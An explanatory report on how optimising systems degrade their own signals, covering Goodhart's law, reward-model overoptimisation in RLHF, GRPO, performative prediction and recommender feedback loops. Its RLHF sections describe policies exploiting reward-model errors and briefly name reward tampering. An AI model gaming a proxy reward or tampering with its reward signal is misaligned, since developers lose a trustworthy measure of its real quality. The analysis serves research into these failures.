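# Self-reinforcing degradation: how optimising systems erode the signals they rely on

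## What does an optimiser need from its signal?

Self-reinforcing degradation is a process in which a system damages the information that guides it, then does further damage because that information is worse. It can arise wherever a system adjusts its behaviour to measurements that its behaviour affects. Recommendation services, crime prediction, language model training and institutions such as schools all contain such feedback loops.

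A video service might record which suggested videos its viewers click, train its suggestion model on those clicks overnight, and show new suggestions the next day, which produce that day's clicks. An optimiser is any process that repeatedly changes its behaviour to raise a score. In this example, it is the training procedure together with the model it adjusts. The signal is the information that guides these changes, here the clicks. The target is whatever the signal ought to stand for, here the viewers' real interest in the videos.

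The training procedure uses only the clicks. If clicks stop reflecting interest, training still optimises for clicks. The clicks are also a biased sample, since nobody can click a suggestion that never appeared. None of this requires a mind or an intention. A school that changes its teaching every year to raise its exam results is an optimiser in the same sense, with the results as its signal and the pupils' learning as its target.

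### Three properties a signal can lose

A useful signal has fidelity, resolution and independence. This three-part division is the report's own. Fidelity is how closely the signal tracks the target, resolution is how finely it separates a better option from a worse one, and independence is how free it is from the influence of the optimiser it guides. A signal can lose any one of these properties alone, though it often loses all three together.

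Suppose the video service shows its catalogue in random order to people who have never used it, and ranks the videos by how many seconds these people watch. The optimiser has not influenced these viewers, and seconds are a fine-grained measure. The signal lacks only fidelity, because a dull two-hour film collects more seconds than a brilliant three-minute clip, so the ranking mostly reflects length.

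An optimiser also needs a signal with enough resolution to distinguish between its options. Suppose the same new viewers honestly answer yes or no when asked whether a video was worth their time. If everyone says yes to 99 videos in every 100, the answers are true and independent, but they don't help the optimiser choose among those 99.

A loss of independence is the hardest to notice. Suppose the service asks for a rating out of 100 and prints its own predicted rating beside the form. If the predictions are excellent and viewers copy them, the ratings will be accurate and finely graded, and a check of their quality would find no fault, but they will contain no information that the service did not already have. If the predictions later go wrong, the ratings will go wrong with them, and the service will take their agreement as evidence that the predictions are right.

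Each problem also needs a different repair. A finer question restores resolution and a better question restores fidelity, but neither helps with copied ratings. Correcting those requires an outside reference, which is a measurement the optimiser does not influence, such as ratings from viewers who never saw the prediction.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The best-known statement of the problem came out of British monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money people and firms hold depends in a fairly stable way on incomes and interest rates. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the Bank used this result to argue for dropping direct limits on bank lending, because officials could manage the growth of money through interest rates alone if the relationship held. The authorities adopted the new approach in 1971.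 In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Within a couple of years the relationship broke down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed loose policy. Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the reform itself, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive rates, so that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The equation for narrow money, which excludes interest-bearing deposits, held up. He noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the equation that failed most clearly was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

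Goodhart made this point in what he calls a jocular footnote, written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published the following year. An observed statistical regularity, he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His claim was about a correlation that people had observed before anyone tried to use it for control. The slogan that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target is a later and much broader paraphrase.

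Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, reached a related conclusion in the same period. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his cases was a teaching scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test, so the scores stopped being good evidence of learning and the teaching got worse. Goodhart's footnote doesn't mention this second harm, which matters here because it means a loop can damage its target as well as its signal.

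### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Both laws describe a result without explaining its mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

In the regressional variant, which affects every inexact measure, picking the options with the highest scores also favours those whose errors inflate their scores. Suppose a video's score is its true quality plus random noise, each normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. The highest-scoring video out of four then has an average score of about 1.46 and an average quality of 0.73. The highest-scoring out of sixteen has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. Selecting from more videos still yields better ones in this simple case, but the scores overstate their quality by a growing margin.

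In the extremal variant, selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage.

The causal variant occurs when the optimiser's intervention changes the relationship. If a planner builds many windmills in one area based on past wind measurements, the windmills may alter the wind enough to make those measurements obsolete. A teacher who rewrites pupils' marks is a cruder case, close to what researchers call reward tampering.

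In the adversarial variant, other agents exploit the measure to serve their own aims. The usual example, which may never have happened, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Only some of these failures involve a change in the signal itself. Regressional and extremal failures require only selection. The noise and the wind gauge behave as before, but the optimiser ends up among options for which the signal is a bad guide. Causal failures involve a change, either in the signal or in the process that connects it to the target. Adversarial failures may or may not involve such a change. The cobra breeders changed what a dead cobra was evidence of, whereas an agent who only picks high-scoring options from those already available leaves the measuring process unchanged and makes its existing errors matter more.

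Selection can still turn into intervention over time. If the service trains its next scoring model on the videos that the current model picked, the errors that inflated those videos' scores become part of the next signal. Whether those errors grow or fade depends on the loop gain, which is how much error one unit of error in this round's signal causes in the next round's.

### How a language model gets its reward

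In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, often a neural network, that a system uses to choose its outputs, and a reward is a number that scores them. Training adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. In classic problems such as games, the reward is a fixed part of the environment. No comparable reward exists for a good reply to an anxious user, so developers turned to people's judgements. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

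*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step pipeline. Developers first take a model that has learned only to continue text and train it on example questions and answers until it can follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe was the accepted standard around the release of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

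RLHF is now one component among several, and developers of leading models run many rounds of training. Some train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into a single model. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

The reward model learns from comparisons through a simple formula. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The model assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. For each pair, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser, training lowers the quantity

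−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's. Only the gap between the scores matters. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, stress a limitation of such data: a comparison records which answer won and not why. Any feature that winning answers happen to share can therefore earn a reward, whether or not the people who compared them cared about it.

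A reward model is a proxy, and a policy that chases its score without restraint will find answers that score well and are bad. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. The policy π maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each answer than the starting model did. It is zero when the two models behave identically. A large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. As Hahm and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model was trained. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms that is a guard against extremal failure. It offers much less protection against an error that the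 reward model already makes on ordinary answers.

Best-of-N selection uses the same reward model without changing the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Raising N increases the selection pressure, which makes the pressure easy to vary in experiments. Rejection sampling is similar but also trains the model on the winning answers. Lambert reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

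Group-relative training, usually known by the abbreviation GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Older methods judged each answer against a baseline supplied by an extra network, often about as large as the policy itself. GRPO drops that network and uses the policy's other answers to the same question. The policy writes a group of answers, 64 per question in DeepSeek's experiments, and each answer i receives an advantage

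A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a simpler form of the advantage that subtracts the mean and omits the division.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the version with a verifier, in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An answer's absolute quality matters only through its difference from the rest of its group, which makes the method unusually dependent on resolution.

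*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version that updates the reward model, which may otherwise become too outdated to supervise the changing policy. In each round, the reward model trains on the policy's new answers, with 10 per cent of older data mixed in, and the current policy becomes the new reference point for the divergence penalty. However, this means that the reward model and the reference point both change with the policy they are meant to restrain.

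## When does damage to the signal feed on itself?

A frozen reward model can mislead a policy without getting any worse, because optimisation pushes the policy towards answers on which the model's errors are large. In a feedback loop, the policy's output also changes the next version of the signal, and the damage may then level off or grow from round to round. All three cases can look alike for a while, because scores rise while quality falls short of expectations. Less optimisation is enough to fix the problem with a frozen signal, but a loop may also need a new source of information.

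### Pushing a fixed signal too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the classic measurements of the frozen case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how true quality changes as a policy is optimised harder against a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the measure of true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the frozen proxies. The large model's score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

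Write k for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The true score then followed

k(a − b·k) for best-of-N selection, and k(a − b·log k) for reinforcement learning,

where a measures the initial benefit of optimisation and b how quickly errors eat into it. Under the best-of-N formula, quality peaks at k = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still held, so it passed a real forecast.

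Larger reward models and more data both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. The usual penalty on divergence acted like early stopping. At any given divergence, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

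Gao and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier video example, true quality keeps rising with the proxy score. The fall in true quality therefore points to a different kind of error, such as one that appears only among unusual answers.

The problem also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula used for reinforcement learning fits these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for the policy's tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

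How far a policy can safely go depends on how much preference data lies behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence, p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true quality among answers. The average gain over the starting model cannot exceed roughly

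σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of m normally distributed draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log m). Increasing the divergence K beyond log(pM) brings no further gain that the data can support.

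More data raises this ceiling very slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to a million would raise it by about 22 per cent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted form accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. The ceiling limits what optimisation can gain, but it does not prove that quality must fall beyond it. Both this work and the OpenAI study used neural networks as judges instead of people, whose judgements are less consistent.

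### Must a proxy eventually do harm?

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in space, and the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

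Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. A policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction will at first improve on both. When it reaches a face, it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward. The policy turns again at each new face, and each turn may start a decline in the true reward. A decline is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is wide.

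In tests on small artificial environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments, so the decline was common but not inevitable. The figure depends on the environments and rewards sampled, so it does not estimate how often the decline occurs in real systems.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2020 that optimising a proxy that omits some valuable features must, under a plausible condition, eventually do harm. Part of their argument is secure. If resources are limited, fully optimising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because anything spent on those features could have raised the proxy instead.

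Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that result but disputes compactness, the condition that is supposed to make it harmful. Compactness requires that, for any chosen level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. In a small example that shows the difficulty, true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy counts only x. Starting from x = y = 3, with a true value of 6, an optimiser that raises x alone will lift true value to about 6.58 before resources run out. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y, and it finishes at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, well below its starting value. Starting from x = y = 2, with a true value of 4, it finishes at the same point, which is now an improvement.

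Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one ends in harm and the other in benefit. Neth also finds it too demanding, because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level, and proxies can do harm under those measures too. His main replacement concerns the starting point. If some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's, then fully optimising the proxy will leave things worse than they were. The example meets this condition at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). A weaker condition requires only that the best feasible state keeps some omitted feature above its minimum. It implies that the state that maximises the proxy is worse than the best feasible one, which is true from either starting point. Both conditions describe only the end of the process, not how soon the harm arrives.

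I think this is the more useful way to put the question, because it asks what an organisation already has that its measure ignores.

### When errors return in the next signal

So far the signal has stayed exactly as accurate on any given option as it was at the start. A deliberately simple model shows what changes when the optimiser's output feeds the next signal. It is an illustration and does not describe any particular system:

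next error = g × error + d.

The error might be the share of a video service's recorded ratings that are wrong. The loop gain is g, and d is the new error added each round by ordinary sources, such as viewers pressing the wrong button.

If the gain g is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − g), where d is the error that enters each round. With d = 0.02, it settles at 0.04 for a gain of 0.5 and at 0.20 for a gain of 0.9. The second loop is self-limiting, but its error still reaches ten times d. If g is 1.2, the error keeps growing. Starting from 0.02, it reaches about 0.64 after ten rounds.

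The two larger gains are hard to tell apart early on. Starting from 0.02, the error after three rounds is about 0.07 with a gain of 0.9 and 0.11 with a gain of 1.2. The size of the increases is more informative than the error itself. With a gain of 0.9, each increase is 10 per cent smaller than the one before, and with a gain of 1.2, each is 20 per cent larger.

Now suppose a quarter of the signal comes from an outside reference that contains no errors. Both terms shrink by a quarter, so a gain of 1.2 falls to 0.9, d falls to 0.015, and the error settles at 0.15 instead of growing without limit. With a gain of 1.2, the error settles if the outside share is above one-sixth, while a gain of 2 would require more than half.

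The straight-line model fails once errors become large. With a gain of 1.2, it predicts an error above 1 by the thirteenth round, but a share of ratings cannot exceed 1. In practice, the gain must fall as the error nears its maximum, because few correct ratings remain to spoil. The gain may also be low for small errors and higher for medium ones. Finally, a single number cannot represent errors that differ between groups of viewers.

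### Retraining on data that the model has changed

The theory of performative prediction is the rigorous counterpart of this model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced it in *Performative Prediction* (2020) to study predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the results.

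One of their examples, a biased coin, is the linear model in another form. Suppose an event would happen 60 per cent of the time if nobody forecast it, and each point by which a forecast exceeds 50 per cent adds 0.3 points to the event's probability, so the loop gain is 0.3. A forecast of 60 per cent produces a frequency of 63 per cent. Retraining raises the forecast to 63 per cent, which produces a frequency of 63.9 per cent, and with further retraining both settle at about 64.3 per cent.

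At that point the forecast is calibrated, since the event happens exactly as often as predicted. But the forecast itself caused more than four of those percentage points, and comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal this effect. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) describes an extreme version, in which feedback drives a model's measured errors towards zero.

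The general theorem covers models with many parameters, written together as θ. Deploying the model θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. Three quantities decide whether this converges:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε, where the difference is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
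- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. (It is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF.)
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning the least curvature it has in any direction. A high γ holds the fitted model firmly in place when the data shift.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain, and the condition keeps it below 1.

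Perdomo and colleagues also show that the guarantee disappears if any one of the assumptions fails. Retraining can then oscillate rather than diverge. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one-half and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. In a simulation with credit data on 18,357 people, applicants adjusted details such as their number of credit lines to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. A version with gradual model updates also converged when applicants responded weakly, even though none of the settings met its theoretical condition for guaranteed convergence. Failing the condition is therefore a warning sign, but it does not mean that the system will collapse.

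*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. The linear model suggests that averaging the last two rounds stops the growth in a loop with a gain of −1.2, which overshoots in alternate directions, but only slows it in a loop with a gain of +1.2. Earlier models also influenced the earlier data, so those data can't replace an outside reference.

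### Stable is not the same as good

A stable model is the best response to the data it produces, but another model might produce different data and predict them much better. In the forecasting example, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75 per cent, although the event then happens only 67.5 per cent of the time. Exaggerating lowers the error because it moves the event's probability further from 50 per cent, which makes the event easier to predict. This may suit the forecaster but be no better for the people concerned.

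Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that repeated retraining can converge to the worst available model. In their example, deploying a model with parameter θ moves the data to z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Take β = γ = 1, ε = 0.7 and θ between −1 and 1. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.7, so the model converges to 0. But a deployed model's loss on the data it produces is −0.2θ², which is lowest at the two ends of the range and highest at 0, where retraining converges. The same can happen whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where convergence is still guaranteed.

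Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, which is reassuring when feedback is weak. In this example, however, the permitted distance is so large that the bound rules nothing out. Convergence is therefore evidence that damage has stopped growing, but it doesn't show how much damage there is.

### Why many loops settle

Control engineers have long known that feedback which amplifies a disturbance does not always make it grow without limit. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this to automated decisions. Amplifying feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems. Real systems have limits, such as a finite number of users or a score that cannot exceed 100 per cent, and these can stabilise a loop. Corrective feedback, meanwhile, can cause oscillation.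 Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to examine where a loop ends up, and conclude that feedback often drives such systems to a stable equilibrium.

They distinguish five loops according to what a decision changes, and simulate each one in a recommender that serves two groups of users.

| Loop | What a decision changes | Where the simulation settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who stays in the system | One group fell from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users |
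| Individual | People's real interests | Interests polarised |
| Feature | The recorded evidence about people | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Errors vanished quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The result the system tries to predict | Predictions ended about 0.2 from true interest, on a scale of 0 to 1 |

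Any of these loops can occur alongside the others, and some become adversarial when people change their behaviour to get a better decision. Feedback does not always do damage, since in the feature loop it supplied new and accurate evidence.

The argument for equilibrium is mathematically sound, but the evidence for it here comes from simulations whose rules the researchers chose, not from records of deployed systems. Because of random disturbances, a real loop would also fluctuate within a region instead of stopping at a point. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which a learning loop approaches a bounded region whose size depends on the remaining noise.

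### Thresholds and lasting damage

A loop with limits cannot sustain a gain above 1 for ever. *A dichotomy for a class of cyclic delay systems*, a mathematical paper on components that influence one another in a ring, proves a precise version of this for bounded, amplifying feedback. Almost every path ends at an equilibrium where the gain is at most 1, and equilibria with a gain above 1 repel nearby paths. Such an equilibrium can act as a threshold between a healthy state and a damaged one.

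A curved version of the earlier model makes this concrete. The numbers are again only illustrative:

next error = d + 0.8 × error² / (error² + 0.09).

With d = 0.02, the error has three equilibria, at about 0.03, 0.10 and 0.69. The gain at the middle one is 1.44. An error just below 0.10 shrinks to 0.03, while an error just above it grows to 0.69.

If the fresh error d rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the healthy equilibrium disappears and the error slowly climbs to about 0.71. Returning d to 0.02 lowers the error only to 0.69. Even removing fresh error altogether leaves it at 0.66, because the damage now sustains itself.

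Preventing collapse in this model also takes a much smaller share of outside reference than reversing it. If 5 per cent of the signal had come from an error-free outside reference, the rise in d would not have caused the loop to collapse. After the collapse, with d back at 0.02, a share of 25 per cent is too small to restore the healthy state, but 30 per cent is enough. Once the error has fallen below the threshold, the loop will stay healthy without the reference.

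Damage can also last because the source of correct information is gone. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that works poorly for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, it no longer receives the recordings that would improve it for them, and changing the training procedure will not by itself bring those recordings back.

### Stop the optimiser and see whether the signal recovers

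These distinctions suggest a practical test, though it is inferred from the models above and is not an established procedure. The test is to remove the optimiser's influence on the signal, then compare the signal with an outside reference over time. Pausing the optimiser's learning is not enough, because a recommender that no longer learns still determines what people can click. For example, a service could show some viewers a random selection of videos for several weeks and follow their ratings.

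Optimisation does not damage a frozen signal. A frozen reward model still scores ordinary answers as accurately as before, so returning to the starting policy removes the problem at once. If a loop has damaged the signal reversibly, accuracy improves once the optimiser's output stops entering the data. If accuracy stays low even then, the loop may have crossed a threshold, or the people and records that kept the signal accurate may have changed or disappeared.

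A loop can recover after someone cuts it even if it was not self-limiting. In the linear model, a loop with a gain of 1.2 recovers completely if it is cut after ten rounds, but starts to run away again as soon as it is reconnected. Only the growth of the error while the loop is running can distinguish a self-limiting loop from a runaway one. A slow recovery can also look like no recovery, particularly when old data stay in the training set, so the test needs to run for longer than those data remain in use.

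## How does a recommender change the people whose clicks train it?

A recommender can undermine its own signal in two ways. People can click only what it shows them, so narrowing its suggestions also narrows the evidence it collects. Exposure can also change what people want. Someone who sees cookery videos every day may grow fonder of them or tire of them, and either way the recommender has changed the preferences it is trying to predict. Clicks may still accurately reflect the person's present interests, even though the recommender helped shape those interests.

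In public debate, the terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" often cover two problems at once, but *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) defines them separately. A filter bubble occurs when a recommender selects limited content for a person. An echo chamber occurs when repeated exposure to something strengthens or weakens a person's interest in it. Neither definition is specific to politics, and a growing dislike also counts as an echo chamber.

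### Interest as a moving quantity

In the model that Jiang and colleagues built at DeepMind, a person has an interest μ_t(a) in each item a at step t. It is a positive number if they like the item and a negative one if they don't. The recommender shows a few items, the person clicks some of them, and the recommender updates its estimates. The person's interests may change as well. Jiang and colleagues measure the total change by the distance between present and initial interests, and define two ways in which it can become extreme:

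- Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance exceeds every possible limit again and again, though it may shrink in between.
- Interest is strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance eventually passes every limit and stays beyond it.

The two main theorems separate the person from the recommender by assuming that the person sees a single item for ever. Each showing changes their interest by a random amount whose distribution depends only on their current interest. The first theorem also assumes a threshold at or above which interest always has some chance of rising, and at or below which it always has some chance of falling. Given a technical continuity condition, interest is then weakly degenerate. In the proof, a run of outward steps long enough to leave any given bounded range has at least some fixed positive probability from every point in that range,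 so with unlimited showings interest eventually leaves it.

Weak degeneracy can't distinguish a self-limiting loop from a runaway one. Suppose each showing halves a person's interest, a gain of 0.5, and adds normally distributed noise. The halving constantly pulls interest back towards zero, but the loop still meets the theorem's conditions because the noise will eventually push interest past any limit.

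The second theorem also assumes that no single change in interest exceeds some fixed size, and that when interest is already extreme, each change makes it more extreme by at least a fixed amount on average. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and doesn't come back. This result depends heavily on the second assumption, which would fail if people tired of things they saw too often. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real dynamics of people's interests are usually unknown. They think the recommender can speed up or slow down degeneration, but whether it happens depends on the person.

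Interest cannot be infinite, but the results also hold on a bounded scale, where degeneration means approaching one end. If the probability of a click is σ(μ), where σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula, that probability approaches 100 per cent as μ grows without limit. Limits can stabilise a loop, but this loop settles at the extreme, so the limit does not prevent the damage.

### Accuracy and exploration can speed up the drift

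Jiang and colleagues then simulated one user and 100 items. The user's initial interest in each item was a random number between −1 and 1. The recommender showed five items per step for 5,000 steps. Each item had its own δ, between −0.01 and 0.01. A click changed the user's interest in the item by δ, and a showing without a click changed it by −δ. They averaged the results over 30 runs. At the maximum δ, an item with an initial interest of 1 starts with a click probability of 73 per cent and takes about 450 showings to reach 99 per cent.

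The simulation compared five algorithms, listed here from the fastest drift to the slowest.

| Algorithm | How it chooses five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Takes the items with the highest δ, which it knows exactly |
| Oracle | Takes the items with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record so far and takes the highest |
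| Upper confidence bound | Takes items it has never shown, then those with the highest optimistic estimates |
| Random | Chooses at random |

Under every algorithm except the random one, both the suggestions and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items.

The Oracle makes no errors about what the user likes, but it caused faster drift than the two algorithms that had to learn from clicks. It always shows the user's favourites, which attract the most clicks, and those clicks strengthen the user's preference for them. A less accurate recommender sometimes shows other items, which weakens the loop. The Optimal Oracle caused even faster drift because it selects items for how much they will change the user. It also gets the most clicks in the long run, so a system that maximises clicks might have an incentive to change its users.

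The general argument that perfect accuracy is fastest depends on what Jiang and colleagues call the surfacing assumption, which is that the items in which a user's interest grows fastest will, after enough time, also be the user's favourites. A recommender that picks the favourites is then also picking the items in which interest grows fastest.

This assumption also explains why random exploration can speed up the drift, as it did when Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the Oracle's scores. Without noise, the Oracle can get stuck on the user's initial favourites, some of which may reinforce themselves only weakly. Noise occasionally brings up another item, which can overtake them if it reinforces itself more strongly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again by spreading recommendations across more items. Exploration is a standard remedy for narrow evidence, but here it also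 helps the recommender find the items that change people most.

In the simulation, interest tends to run away for only half of the items, although Jiang and colleagues say that, by their second theorem, it must do so for every item. The average change in interest per showing is δ(2σ(μ) − 1), which points away from zero only if δ is positive. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song, and interest drifts back towards zero. The suggestions still narrow, because items that people tire of drop out of the top five and others replace them. A recommender that ranks by current interest can therefore narrow its suggestions even if most tastes aren't self-reinforcing, as long as it finds a few that are.

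### New items help only if people see them

One remedy is to cap how often a person sees any item. A recommender that shows five items per step, with a cap of 100 showings each, uses up at least one item every 20 steps. The pool of candidates must therefore grow at least in proportion to time. If it grows more slowly, the average number of showings per item rises indefinitely and eventually exceeds any fixed cap. This is a worst-case requirement, since items that people tire of need no cap.

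Adding new items to the pool does not by itself prevent degeneration. In simulations of 10,000 steps, both Oracles caused degeneration at every rate of growth, because nothing made them show the new items. Thompson sampling stopped it when the pool grew linearly. Random choice and the upper-confidence-bound algorithm appeared to stop it even when the pool grew only with the square root of time. This may not contradict the argument, because the run may have been too short to reveal a slow drift. By its end, about 600 items had shared 50,000 showings, or roughly 83 each, enough to move interest in an average item by at most 0.83.

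Whether new items help also depends on what counts as an item. In this model, an item can be a single video or a whole subject, and interest in one never affects interest in another, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation. If watching football videos makes someone keener on football in general, adding more football videos won't help. It would take new subjects, which appear much more slowly than new videos.

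### Behaviour can converge while tastes stay fixed

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied a case in which people's tastes never change. Algorithmic confounding occurs when a platform treats clicks as evidence of preferences alone, even though earlier recommendations also influenced them.

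Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving in each round. Before choosing, users knew on average 98 per cent of an item's value to them. They multiplied each item's known value by n^−0.8, where n is its position in the recommended list, and picked the item with the highest result. A user would therefore choose the first item over the tenth unless the tenth looked more than six times as good. This position effect is strong, but Chaney and colleagues report that other modelling choices gave the same results.

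Some recommenders were trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran unchanged for 50 more. Others started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. The four realistic designs used overall popularity, content labels, social connections, or matrix factorisation, which infers a few hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's choices. The benchmark was an ideal recommender that was given every item's true value to every user. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so only similarity above the benchmark's level suggests a problem.

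After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than they would under an ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, all four designs pushed similarity further and further above that level, without a corresponding gain in value to users. The popularity recommender increased similarity across the whole community the most, and the content recommender had the smallest effect.

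The losses were also unequal. Users who lost more value relative to the ideal recommender had generally become more similar to their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes fare worst because a model with few dimensions represents them poorly. Poor representation could explain both the lost value and the similarity, so the correlation doesn't prove that becoming more similar caused the loss.

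Confounding can also hide the problem from the people running the platform. If they test a new recommender on clicks collected under the old one, the test favours designs that resemble the old one.

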